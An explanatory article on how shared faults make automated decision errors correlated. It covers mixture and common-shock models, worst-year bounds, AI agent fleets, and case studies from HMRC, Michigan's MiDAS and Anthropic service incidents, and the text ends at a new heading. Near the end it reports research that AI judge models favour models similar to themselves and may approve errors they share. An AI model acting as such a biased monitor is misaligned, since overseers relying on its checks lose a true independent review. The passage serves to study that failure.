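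The logit-normal model assumes that the logarithm of the odds of an error, ln(Q/(1 − Q)), follows a normal distribution. At error rates as low as 0.1%, the odds almost equal the rate, so a typical bad year multiplies the rate by some factor and a typical good year divides it by about the same factor.

For all three distributions, p and ρ determine both parameters. Frey and McNeil compared them for 1,000 borrowers with a default probability of 5% and a ρ of 0.0255. The 99th percentile was 162 defaults with a distribution very close to the beta, 169 with the probit-normal and 175 with the logit-normal. At the 99.9th percentile, the figures were 218, 241 and 265. In a later paper, Frey and McNeil again found that the distributions diverged only beyond the 99th percentile. They concluded that the choice between them matters little in practice once p and ρ are fixed. Doria and colleagues chose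 the beta distribution for this reason.

That conclusion does not hold for every error rate and correlation. The ratio of ρ to p determines how widely the rate varies relative to its average. In the 2002 comparison this ratio was about one half, and in a second group of borrowers it was slightly above 1. For an automated system with an error rate of 0.1%, a ρ of 0.01 gives a ratio of 10. The next table compares the three distributions for the same million decisions.

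| Error correlation ρ | Distribution of the rate | Median yearly total | 1-in-100-year total | 1-in-1,000-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Beta | 967 | 1,880 | 2,270 |
| | Probit-normal | 957 | 1,940 | 2,420 |
| | Logit-normal | 954 | 1,960 | 2,480 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Beta | 693 | 4,600 | 6,900 |
| | Probit-normal | 699 | 4,890 | 8,590 |
| | Logit-normal | 707 | 4,910 | 9,240 |
| 1 in 100 | Beta | 6 | 15,900 | 33,500 |
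| | Probit-normal | 165 | 13,400 | 38,900 |
| | Logit-normal | 280 | 11,500 | 38,000 |

For the two lower correlations, the 1-in-100-year totals differ by at most 7% across the three distributions, which agrees with Frey and McNeil's conclusion. When ρ is one in 100, the beta distribution gives a 1-in-100-year total almost 40% higher than the logit-normal does, but the lowest 1-in-1,000-year total of the three. The medians differ even more, with 6 errors under the beta distribution and 280 under the logit-normal. The median of 6 therefore partly reflects the beta distribution's shape. Under all three distributions, the typical year still has far fewer errors than the average, and the number falls as the correlation rises.

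## What happens when one fault hits many cases at once?

The beta, probit-normal and logit-normal distributions let the yearly error rate take any value within a range. That suits causes that vary by degree, such as the state of the economy, but a software fault is usually either present or absent. The simplest model of such a fault is a mixture model with only two possible error rates. In an ordinary year the system gets a share p₀ of its decisions wrong. Each year has a probability q of a common shock, a single fault that raises the error rate to p₁ for the whole year. In the program office, q is one in ten, p₀ is zero and p₁ is 1%.

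### Shocks to engines and reactors

The mathematics comes from engineering. Marshall and Olkin (1966), in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution*, which appeared in a statistics journal the following year, studied machines whose components can fail at the same moment. One of their examples is a jet engine that explodes and destroys the engine next to it. In their basic model, three independent streams of shocks strike a machine with two components. One stream destroys only component 1, one destroys only component 2, and one destroys both. If the shocks arrive at rates λ₁, λ₂ and λ₁₂, the probability that component 1 is still working at time s and component 2 at time t is:

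P[X > s, Y > t] = exp(−λ₁s − λ₂t − λ₁₂ max(s, t))

X and Y are the lifetimes of the two components. Each term in the exponent accounts for one stream of shocks. The last term contains the later of the two times because a joint shock before then would destroy a component that still has to work. The correlation between the lifetimes is λ₁₂/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₁₂), the share of all shocks that hit both components.

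Marshall and Olkin compared this machine with one whose components have the same individual lifetimes but fail independently. Joint shocks make it more likely that both components are working at a given time, and also that both have failed. Shared faults in a year's decisions similarly make both very good and very bad years more common.

The model still works if a component can survive a shock, and it extends to any number of components, with a separate stream of shocks for every possible group. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, call it the canonical model of common shocks and describe the shock models used in nuclear safety analysis as special cases of it.

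William Vesely introduced the best known of these, the binomial failure rate model, in 1977. *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* (Atwood, 1980) describes shocks that strike a group of identical components at random times. In each shock, every component has the same chance of failing, independently of the others, so the number that fail follows a binomial distribution. Components can also fail individually, without a shock. If you replace the components with a year's decisions and let the shock last all year, you get the two-rate model above.

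Atwood also mentions a report of 96 control rods, which regulate a reactor's chain reaction, that had failed to insert fully. The report suggested that oil had leaked past 96 independent piston seals. Atwood did not believe this was a coincidence and assumed the failures had a common cause that nobody had recognized. Even if each seal independently leaked half the time, all 96 would leak only about once in 8 × 10²⁸ trials.

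Vesely's model fits some systems poorly because it has only one kind of shock. Kvam (1993) explains in *Computational problems with binomial failure rate model and incomplete common cause failure* that a system may withstand frequent minor shocks and still be vulnerable to a rare event that disables nearly everything. In 1986, Atwood therefore added a separate "lethal" shock that destroys all the components at once.

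An automated system can also have both kinds. Suppose a system makes 830 wrong decisions in an ordinary year. One year in five, a minor shock adds 500, and one year in 200, a major shock adds 14,000. The average is again 1,000, and ρ is about 0.001. Major shocks cause 96% of the variance due to shocks, but an operator has a 95% chance of running the system for ten years without one.

By 1993 the nuclear industry had mostly turned to simpler models, such as the beta factor, the share of a component's failure rate that it has in common with another component. Kvam objects that these models do not describe the shocks, so they give no clear way to apply results from one group of components to a group of a different size. Kvam argues, against Atwood, that in a shock model the frequency of shocks and each component's chance of failing can stay the same when the group grows. If that holds for an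 automated system, an operator who doubles the caseload can keep q, p₀ and p₁ and change only N.

The number of extra failures a fault causes in a year is the number of cases it reaches multiplied by the rise in their error rate. A fault that adds 0.7 percentage points to the error rate of all one million claims causes 7,000 extra failures, and so does one that adds 70 points to the error rate of only 10,000 claims.

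Faults that cause the same number of failures can also affect different people. Insurers have used common-shock models since 2003, according to Taylor's *Log normal claim models with common shocks* (2022). The shocks in these models usually add an amount to the claims in each part of the business, which can be large relative to a small part and small relative to a large one. Taylor proposes shocks that multiply the claims instead. In the earlier example, 100,000 hard claims had an error rate of 0.91% and 900,000 easy ones had a rate of 0.01%. A fault that adds one percentage point to every claim's error rate and a fault that multiplies every rate by 11 both produce 11,000 failures, but about 9,100 of these are easy claims in the first case and about 10,000 are hard claims in the second.

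### Equal rates and correlations, unequal worst years

Averaging over ordinary years and shock years gives the long-run error rate. The error correlation is again the variance of the yearly rate divided by p(1 − p):

p = (1 − q)p₀ + q p₁

ρ = q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)² / (p(1 − p))

These are two equations for three unknowns, so an operator who knows both p and ρ exactly still doesn't know how often the shock strikes or how large it is. Solving for the two rates gives:

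p₀ = p − √(ρp(1 − p)) × √(q/(1 − q))

p₁ = p + √(ρp(1 − p)) × √((1 − q)/q)

If p and ρ are both 0.001 and the shock happens one year in 50, the system makes 857 errors in an ordinary year and about 8,000 in a shock year. Shock years are the worst 2% of years, so the 1-in-100-year total is their median, about 8,000.

If the shock strikes only one year in 200, it has to be larger to produce the same correlation, and it causes about 15,100 failures. Because shock years are now only the worst 0.5% of years, the 1-in-100-year total comes from a bad year without a shock, and is about 1,010. That is lower than the binomial figure of 1,074, even though a shock year has about fifteen times the average number of failures. The chance of at least one shock year in 30 years is 14%.

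| Yearly probability of a shock | Failures in an ordinary year | Failures in a shock year | 1-in-100-year total | Expected shortfall (worst 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | about 0 | 2,000 | 2,090 | 2,110 |
| 1 in 10 | 667 | 4,000 | 4,080 | 4,110 |
| 1 in 50 | 857 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,070 |
| 1 in 200 | 929 | 15,100 | 1,010 | 8,060 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 968 | 32,600 | 1,040 | 4,210 |

All five systems average 1,000 errors a year and have the same error correlation and standard deviation. (The table starts at one in two because a more frequent shock would require a negative error rate in ordinary years.) The beta-binomial model gives a 1-in-100-year total of 4,600 for the same p and ρ. The error rate and correlation together therefore do not determine how bad the worst year is.

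Frey and McNeil concluded that the choice of distribution matters little once p and ρ are fixed, but they compared smooth distributions. Their conclusion fails for a rate that jumps between two levels. Whether it holds for a real system depends partly on how many separate faults could strike it. Suppose a system has 20 unrelated possible shocks instead of one, all equally large and each with a yearly probability of 1 in 200. To keep p and ρ at 0.001, each shock has to add about 3,170 failures. The chance that at least one strikes in a given year is then nearly one in ten, and the 1-in-100-year total is about 3,950, fairly close to the beta-binomial figure. A smooth distribution is thus a reasonable approximation for a system with many possible faults of moderate size, but a poor one for a system with a single dominant weakness.

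In the two-rate model, a small change in the probability of a shock can greatly change the 1-in-100-year total. Suppose a system makes 900 errors in an ordinary year and 10,945 in a shock year. If the operator reduces the probability of a shock from 1 in 90 to 1 in 110, the 1-in-100-year total falls from about 10,800 to about 1,000, even though a shock would be as harmful as before and almost as likely. Expected shortfall drops only from about 10,970 to 10,040. An operator who reports only the 1-in-100-year total could present this small improvement as a tenfold reduction in the worst year.

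### The highest possible 1-in-100-year total

p and ρ limit the worst year but do not determine it. They fix the yearly total's average, μ, and standard deviation, σ. Cantelli's inequality then gives the highest possible probability that the total exceeds its average by a given amount t.

To derive it, choose any number c that is zero or greater. Whenever S is at least μ + t, the square (S − μ + c)² is at least (t + c)². The average of this square is σ² + c². A quantity that is never negative can reach a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level, so:

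P[S ≥ μ + t] ≤ (σ² + c²) / (t + c)²

This holds for every c, and the right-hand side is smallest when c is σ²/t. That choice gives Cantelli's inequality:

P[S ≥ μ + t] ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²)

Setting the right-hand side to 1% gives t = √99 × σ, or about 9.95 standard deviations. With p and ρ at 0.001, both the average and the standard deviation are 1,000, so the limit is:

1,000 + 9.95 × 1,000 = 10,950

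No smaller upper limit would hold for every distribution, because a total that takes only two values can reach this one. The inequality becomes an equality if S − μ + c is always either zero or t + c. Here that means a total of 10,950 in 1% of years and about 900 in all the others, which corresponds to a common shock with a yearly probability of 1 in 100. In the two-rate model, chance in individual cases spreads the totals slightly around the two levels, so the highest 1-in-100-year total it can produce is about 10,650, reached when a shock occurs in roughly one year in 99. Expected shortfall has the same upper limit of 10,950, and the two-rate model comes within about five failures of it.

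An operator can therefore use the average plus ten standard deviations as a safe upper estimate of the 1-in-100-year total, whatever causes the errors. This limit is about 4,160 with a ρ of one in 10,000 and about 32,450 with a ρ of one in 100. Both are between two and two and a half times the beta-binomial figure, as in the example above. Few systems will come near the limit, because that requires a single dominant fault with a yearly probability just above 1%. The estimate is also reliable only if the value of ρ is accurate.

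By the same argument in the other direction, the 1-in-100-year total cannot be below about 900, so its full range for this p and ρ is 900 to 10,950.

In *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019) calculated ranges of this kind for groups of 100 borrowers, first fixing only the probability of default. For a million decisions with an error rate of 0.1%, their formula for this case gives a 1-in-100-year total anywhere from zero to just under 100,000. At the top of the range, about 100,000 decisions go wrong in slightly more than 1% of years and none go wrong in the others. Fixing ρ as well narrows the range considerably, but its upper end is still about twelve times its lower end.

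They then fixed the correlation too. Every distribution of the number of defaults with a given probability and correlation is a weighted average of simpler distributions, each with at most three possible values. If each of the simpler distributions stays at or below some number 99% of the time, so does their weighted average. The highest possible 99th percentile therefore belongs to one of the simpler distributions, and a computer can search them all.

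| Default probability | Correlation | Lowest possible 99th percentile | Beta model | Highest possible 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 1/6 | 2 | 29 | 55 |
| 1.7% | 1/2 | 1 | 57 | 93 |
| 26.6% | 1/6 | 38 | 76 | 100 |

In the last row, the beta model gives 76 defaults, while other models with the same default probability and correlation give anything from 38 defaults to all 100. Cantelli's inequality gives limits of 55.5 and 93.1 for the other two rows, which agree with Fontana and colleagues' results after rounding down to whole borrowers. In the last row its limit would be above 100, so the size of the group is what limits the total. (The ranges include some arrangements that no mixture model can produce, such as a fixed quota of defaults, so the range for mixture models may be slightly narrower.)

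Ansari and Lütkebohmert note that limits based only on each borrower's own risk are usually too wide to be useful, so researchers add information about how the risks depend on each other. They explain that banks can usually estimate an individual borrower's default probability reasonably well, but have little information about how defaults occur together because defaults are so rare. An operator with a low error rate and a few years of records faces the same difficulty. The range above would remain even with a perfect estimate of ρ.

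### A floor that more agents cannot lower

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) ask whether a larger fleet of AI agents is safer per agent. Both are researchers at the US Federal Reserve, writing in their own names. They apply the common-shock model to a fleet of agents, which are AI models that take actions instead of only making predictions. All the agents run on the same underlying model, so a bad update can affect them all at once.

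In their model, a shock occurs with probability q and does an amount of harm M to the average agent. Each agent also causes some harm for reasons of its own, with an average of m. The expected harm per agent is then Mq + m. The theorem concerns the expected shortfall of the harm per agent in the worst share 1 − τ of outcomes, where τ might be 95% or 99%. If q is no greater than 1 − τ, then as the fleet grows, expected shortfall approaches:

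M × q/(1 − τ) + m

This expression does not depend on the number of agents. Adding agents lowers expected shortfall towards this floor but never below it, and the floor is higher than the expected harm whenever q is above zero.

Individual harms are independent, so in a large fleet their average is close to m. Average total harm is therefore close to m in ordinary times and M + m during a shock. Shocks occur with probability q, which is at most 1 − τ, so the worst 1 − τ share of outcomes includes all of them. Shocks therefore make up a proportion q/(1 − τ) of these worst outcomes, and averaging harm over the worst outcomes gives the formula.

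Nagaraj and Lee give an example with M = 1, m = 0.15, q = 3% and τ = 95%. The expected harm is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. Three in five of the worst 5% of outcomes include the shock, so the floor on expected shortfall is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, about four times the expected harm. In a simulation with 2,048 agents, expected shortfall was 0.752. Without the shock, it fell towards the expected harm as the number of agents grew.

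The theorem also applies to a program that decides a million claims, with claims in place of agents. If a shock occurs one year in 200, half of the worst 1% of years are shock years. The formula then gives an expected shortfall of about 8,010 failures. The table's figure is about 50 higher because of chance in individual cases. If shocks occur more often than one year in 100, such as one year in 50, all of the worst 1% of years are shock years and the floor is M + m.

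The standard deviation has a similar floor, as the earlier comparison of one million and ten million decisions showed. The theorem shows that expected shortfall also stays well above the average, and by how much. It assumes that all the agents share the shock. Spreading the work across many unrelated models would lower the floor.

### Agents that respond to one another

So far the agents have shared a fault without influencing each other. In practice one agent's output often becomes another's input, so an error can lead to further errors. Nagaraj and Lee represent this by letting each agent add to its own harm a share λ of the average harm of the other agents. Averaging over the whole fleet gives:

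Average harm = (shock + average individual harm) + λ × average harm

Average harm = (shock + average individual harm) / (1 − λ)

Responding to one another therefore multiplies the harm by 1/(1 − λ), which doubles it when λ is 0.5. When λ is 0.6, the floor rises from 0.75 to 1.875, and simulations gave 1.886.

The expected harm rises by the same factor, from 0.18 to 0.45, so the worst outcomes are still about four times as bad as the average. This kind of interaction amplifies a common shock but does not create one, so without a common shock, a large fleet with a constant λ causes more harm on average, though the amount hardly varies.

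The result changes if λ varies. Agents might rely more on each other when time is short or their own evidence is weak. Nagaraj and Lee consider a fleet in which no two agents share a model, a tool or any other source of error, so all individual harms are independent. λ is 0.1 in ordinary conditions and rises to 0.6 in the 3% of cases when conditions are difficult. With an average individual harm of 0.15, the average harm in a large fleet is 0.15/0.9 = 0.167 in ordinary conditions and 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 in difficult ones. This is again a common shock, although the agents share only the conditions in which they interact. Expected shortfall in the worst 5% of outcomes is 0.292, compared with an expected harm of 0.173.

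A fault can also spread from one agent to the next. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, a compromised agent passes the fault on to an average of β others. The fault dies out after reaching a few agents if β is below 1, but if β is above 1 it may reach a share S of the fleet, where S = 1 − e^(−βS). That share is 31% when β is 1.2 and 64% when β is 1.6. A small increase in β can therefore turn an isolated error into a common shock.

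Nagaraj and Lee describe all their parameters as illustrative and leave estimating them from real deployments to future work. No experiment has yet tested their assumption that λ rises in difficult conditions. The closest evidence they cite is a 2025 study by Hansen and Lee, who gave language models a task from an experiment on herding among financial professionals. The models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals, which suggests that λ is normally low. But when instructed to maximize profit, the models began to follow the crowd in some of the situations where doing so was profitable. λ may therefore depend as much on an operator's instructions as on the model.

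## How have shared faults shown up in real systems?

To use a common-shock model, an operator has to estimate how many cases a fault would reach and how long it would last, and documented failures can help with both. The most detailed account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor. It examines a check on Child Benefit that stopped payments to thousands of eligible families.

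### Child Benefit and the missing payroll check

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but HMRC often doesn't learn that they have left, because it may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. In 2024 it began looking for them in airline data held by the Home Office, the ministry in charge of borders. The data come mainly from what passengers tell airlines before they travel, so someone who cancels a trip can still appear to have left the country.

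In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 who seemed to have spent at least 12 weeks abroad. HMRC first removed 79 of them for reasons such as a government posting overseas. Experienced staff then searched payroll tax records and cleared another 527 who showed signs of still having a job in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 61% of them ineligible.

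HMRC had planned to use experienced staff for the full rollout too, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. The payroll check requires judgement, because a pension or a foreign employer can make the records misleading. HMRC therefore moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension. Staff agreed to this change at a workshop in May 2025, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

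In the rollout, the Home Office also searched five years of travel records, instead of the 12 months searched in the pilot. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout began, because the share of claimants who matched stayed about the same. By October 2025, HMRC had opened enquiries into 23,794 claimants and suspended all their payments.

| | Pilot (2024) | First rollout (2025) |
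|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Found eligible | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (before suspension) | 5,327 (after suspension) |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 |
| Eligible or cleared, as a share of matches | 46% | 59% |
| Eligible or cleared, as a share of suspensions | 39% | 59% |

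The National Audit Office says the two stages are hard to compare because the payroll check came at different points. It therefore uses the share of matches found eligible or cleared, which rose from 46% to 59%. HMRC attributes the rise to a lower standard of proof, because once problems emerged it let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. The auditors agree that this probably made it easier to pass, and the later payroll check was also less strict than the original. Some of the 14,156 people found eligible or cleared may therefore have had no right to the money. If the true share was still 46%, about 11,000 suspensions were wrong.

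The share of matches is the fairer comparison between the two groups of claimants, but it leaves out part of the harm, because the 527 people cleared in the pilot never lost a payment. Among claimants whose payments HMRC suspended, the share who were eligible or cleared rose from 39% to 59%, and their number rose tenfold, from 1,411 to 14,156. Most of the increase in number came from HMRC suspending 6.5 times as many people as in the pilot, though each suspension was also about 1.5 times as likely to be wrong.

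Some claimants had almost no chance of passing the data match. The rollout used only flight data, and nobody records crossings of the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland. A person who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland would therefore appear never to have returned, and this gap affected everyone who took that route. About 800 of the claimants in the rollout lived in Northern Ireland, but the National Audit Office doesn't say how many of them were eligible. HMRC later excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland from the checks. It also excluded those who had travelled elsewhere, but included them again in April 2026 because they were ineligible about as often as claimants in the rest of the UK.

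### One family in 490

The 14,156 suspensions amount to about 0.2% of all 6.9 million families, or one family in 490. (The National Audit Office also published a summary with a figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants, or about 0.13%, which leaves out everyone cleared by the payroll check.) Before the rollout, HMRC had estimated that the check would catch eligible claimants amounting to less than 1% of all recipients, and that proving their entitlement would be a small burden. The first estimate was correct, but claimants made more than 22,500 calls about the check, some reported distress at the sudden loss of income, and HMRC had to stop opening cases.

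The figures of 0.2% and 59% are both measures of the same event. An operator who watches only the error rate across the whole caseload would see 99.8% of families unaffected, close to the 99.9% accuracy of the invented offices.

### The last two weeks

In August and early September 2025, HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries in a typical week. The weekly number then rose, reaching 5,240 in the week of 20 October. Problems became apparent in mid-October, and HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month. The National Audit Office credits HMRC with changing course within two to four weeks, but HMRC opened 9,839 enquiries, about 41% of the total, in the two weeks from 13 October. At the early average of roughly 290 a week, the same 13 weeks would have produced about 3,700 suspensions.

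The exposure window is the time from when a shared fault starts until it stops affecting decisions. Here it lasted about three months, but the number of people the fault reached depended mostly on the pace of decisions at the end.

HMRC had no direct measure of how the check affected claimants, and complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise. It noticed the problem through telephone calls, press reports and questions from Members of Parliament. In the week of 13 October, claimants made 2,156 calls, equal to 13% of active enquiries. The proportion had already been 10% in the week of 11 August, but an unusual proportion is easy to overlook when it amounts to only 85 calls.

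At the end of October, HMRC began running a simplified payroll check on the open cases, and by mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments. By the end of December it had finished 93% of the enquiries into eligible claimants, leaving about 1,000 still waiting. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

The second rollout began in March 2026. Claimants now have a month to respond before HMRC suspends payments, the payroll check comes first again, and the travel data include ferries and Channel Tunnel trains. HMRC capped new cases at 50 a week at first and had a separate team check the handling of every case. At that pace, a fault that lasted 13 weeks would reach 650 claimants. HMRC raised the cap to 100 a week in the second half of April. The National Audit Office wants HMRC to keep using such data, since the first rollout also found 9,010 ineligible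 claimants and saved an estimated £60 million.

The Home Office matched the data by computer, but HMRC told the auditors that its staff decided whether to open enquiries, suspend payments and end entitlement, without automated decision-making. The errors were still correlated because the staff worked from the same travel data and the same instructions, which no longer included checking the payroll records first. A person who approves each case can catch a shared fault only if they have information that the fault has not affected.

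### Michigan's fraud findings

In the US state of Michigan, the Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits, and the system made many of the decisions itself. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press and described by Government Technology point to a major fault in how MiDAS imported data. It often accused people of fraud without having all the information it needed. People lost tax refunds and had money taken from their wages.

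The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. The program had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of these, or about 34,000, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an earlier review of some of the automated cases found 93% of those wrong. The 85% is the better figure because it covers every automated case with a penalty and no appeal. Like the 59% in the Child Benefit case, it is a share of fraud findings, so the error rate across everyone who claimed unemployment benefit must have been far lower.

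WKAR (2017) reports about 44,000 reversals in total, so around 10,000 must have come from the other 22,589 cases, which the program had not decided on its own. More than 40% of those cases were reversed. Human involvement seems to have reduced the share of wrong findings by about half, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

The fault lasted about 22 months, much longer than the one at HMRC. Government Technology reports that, based on the records, officials should have known about the data problem more than a year before August 2015. If they had stopped the program then, people would have been exposed to the fault for less than half as long.

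The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case in August 2015, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). Some cases that the program had not decided alone were also reversed, which suggests that staff review would not have been enough without better data. By August 2017 the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people and was refunding $20.8 million.

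### Two runs of faults at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has published two accounts of periods when its service got worse. The faults affected the quality of answers, not decisions about benefits, but they spread in a similar way, since a single change to a server or product can reach every user it applies to on the same day.

The first period was August and September 2025. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), written for Anthropic, describes three overlapping faults. On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent far more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure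 Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives the same figure.

Both percentages count misrouted requests, and a misrouted request could still get a good answer. Although the fault initially affected only 0.8% of requests, about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have to send about 45 requests to have a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong server. But the routing was "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. The errors were therefore correlated within a conversation as well as across the service.

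Because of differences in the servers, the routing error was much rarer when people used the same model through Amazon or Google. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

The other two faults in 2025 came from Anthropic's use of Google's AI chips. One made the models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other was a bug in the software that prepares models to run on the chips. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for a smaller bug, which happened to suppress this deeper one too. When they removed the workaround in late August 2025, the deeper bug began to affect answers. As with the routing error, a routine change turned a minor or dormant flaw into a serious one. An operator who reviews each change only for new mistakes could miss this kind of shock.

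The second period was March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect developers who connected to the models directly.

| Fault | Started | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 days |
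| Stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 days |
| Chip software fault | 25 August 2025 | 12 September 2025 | 18 days |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
| Limit on length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 days |

(The end dates are those of the main fix for each fault. The routing fix took until 18 September 2025 to reach all servers.)

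In the change that lasted longest, Anthropic deliberately lowered the amount of reasoning that Claude Code did by default, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results but much faster answers. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default, so one setting lowered quality for most of them at once. Anthropic reversed the change after users complained.

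The next change was meant to delete a model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every turn, and Claude seemed forgetful. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. The newer one, Opus 4.7, found the bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

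The last change was an instruction to the model to keep its answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality, but broader testing afterwards showed a 3% drop on one test.

In both periods, overlapping faults made the cause harder to find. Each fault affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation in quality. Anthropic's incident log for the first period, *Model output quality* (2025), says detailed user reports helped identify the bugs. Anthropic's own evaluations had missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

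After the first period, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the systems that serve users. Mike Hearn, a software engineer quoted by InfoQ, objected that the company was relying even more on evaluations when ordinary software tests seemed to be missing. The faults of 2026 only partly support his objection, because the deletion bug also got past ordinary software tests. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public, and that it will more gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

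### No record of the quiet years

Investigators and journalists write about a system, such as a benefits program, when something has gone wrong. Case reports therefore cover some of the shocks but leave out the years without them, so they aren't enough to estimate how often shocks happen.

Suppose that 100 systems each run for ten years with a 1-in-50 yearly chance of a serious shared fault. Together they will have about 20 bad years, and someone who collects reports might find all 20. A group of 1,000 systems with a 1-in-500 yearly chance would produce the same number of reports over ten years.

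In the common-shock model, the worst year depends heavily on this missing frequency. If a fault like the one at HMRC occurred one year in ten and other years had no wrongful suspensions, the 1-in-100-year total would be about 14,000, but if it occurred one year in 200, the total would be zero. The Child Benefit report is equally consistent with both frequencies.

Counting faults at a single company has the same problem. Anthropic described six faults that occurred between 5 August 2025 and 20 April 2026, which would be eight or nine a year. But that period begins with the first fault and ends with the repair of the last, so the calculation leaves out the quiet months on either side. It also leaves out any faults Anthropic didn't write about because too few users noticed them, and by the same method a company that publishes nothing would appear to have had no faults.

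The reported faults are probably also larger than most. Auditors seldom investigate a fault that wrongly stops ten payments, so an average of published cases would overstate the size of a typical shock. Published cases could also understate how long faults last, because they leave out faults that nobody has found yet. The faulty guidance on Carer's Allowance was in use for more than ten years, and for most of that time a search for published failures would not have found it.

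## How correlated are the errors of today's AI models?

Published reports of failures leave out the years when little went wrong, but tests of AI models record right answers as well as wrong ones. Researchers have compared the errors of hundreds of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Almost all of these studies give several models the same questions, so they measure between-system correlation, not the ρ that widens the spread of the yearly total.

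### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. On Stanford University's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. On a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

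Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for company and, on Hugging Face, model design. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known link, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

This agreement rate does not measure how often two models are wrong on the same question. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong independently, both are wrong on only 1% of questions, but they could still choose the same wrong option for most of that 1%.

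*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) counted joint failures directly. It covered nine commercial systems, three for each of three tasks, with data from 2020 to 2022. In a test with spoken digits, the three systems got 22%, 26% and 47% of recordings wrong. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent. Improvements to the systems did little to reduce joint failures. When a system improved, cases that both its rivals got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct.

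Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy, because two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Their measure is:

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both tests, similarity rose with accuracy. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for the judged models' accuracy. A model that checks another's work may therefore approve errors it would have made itself.

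### Correlations on the same case

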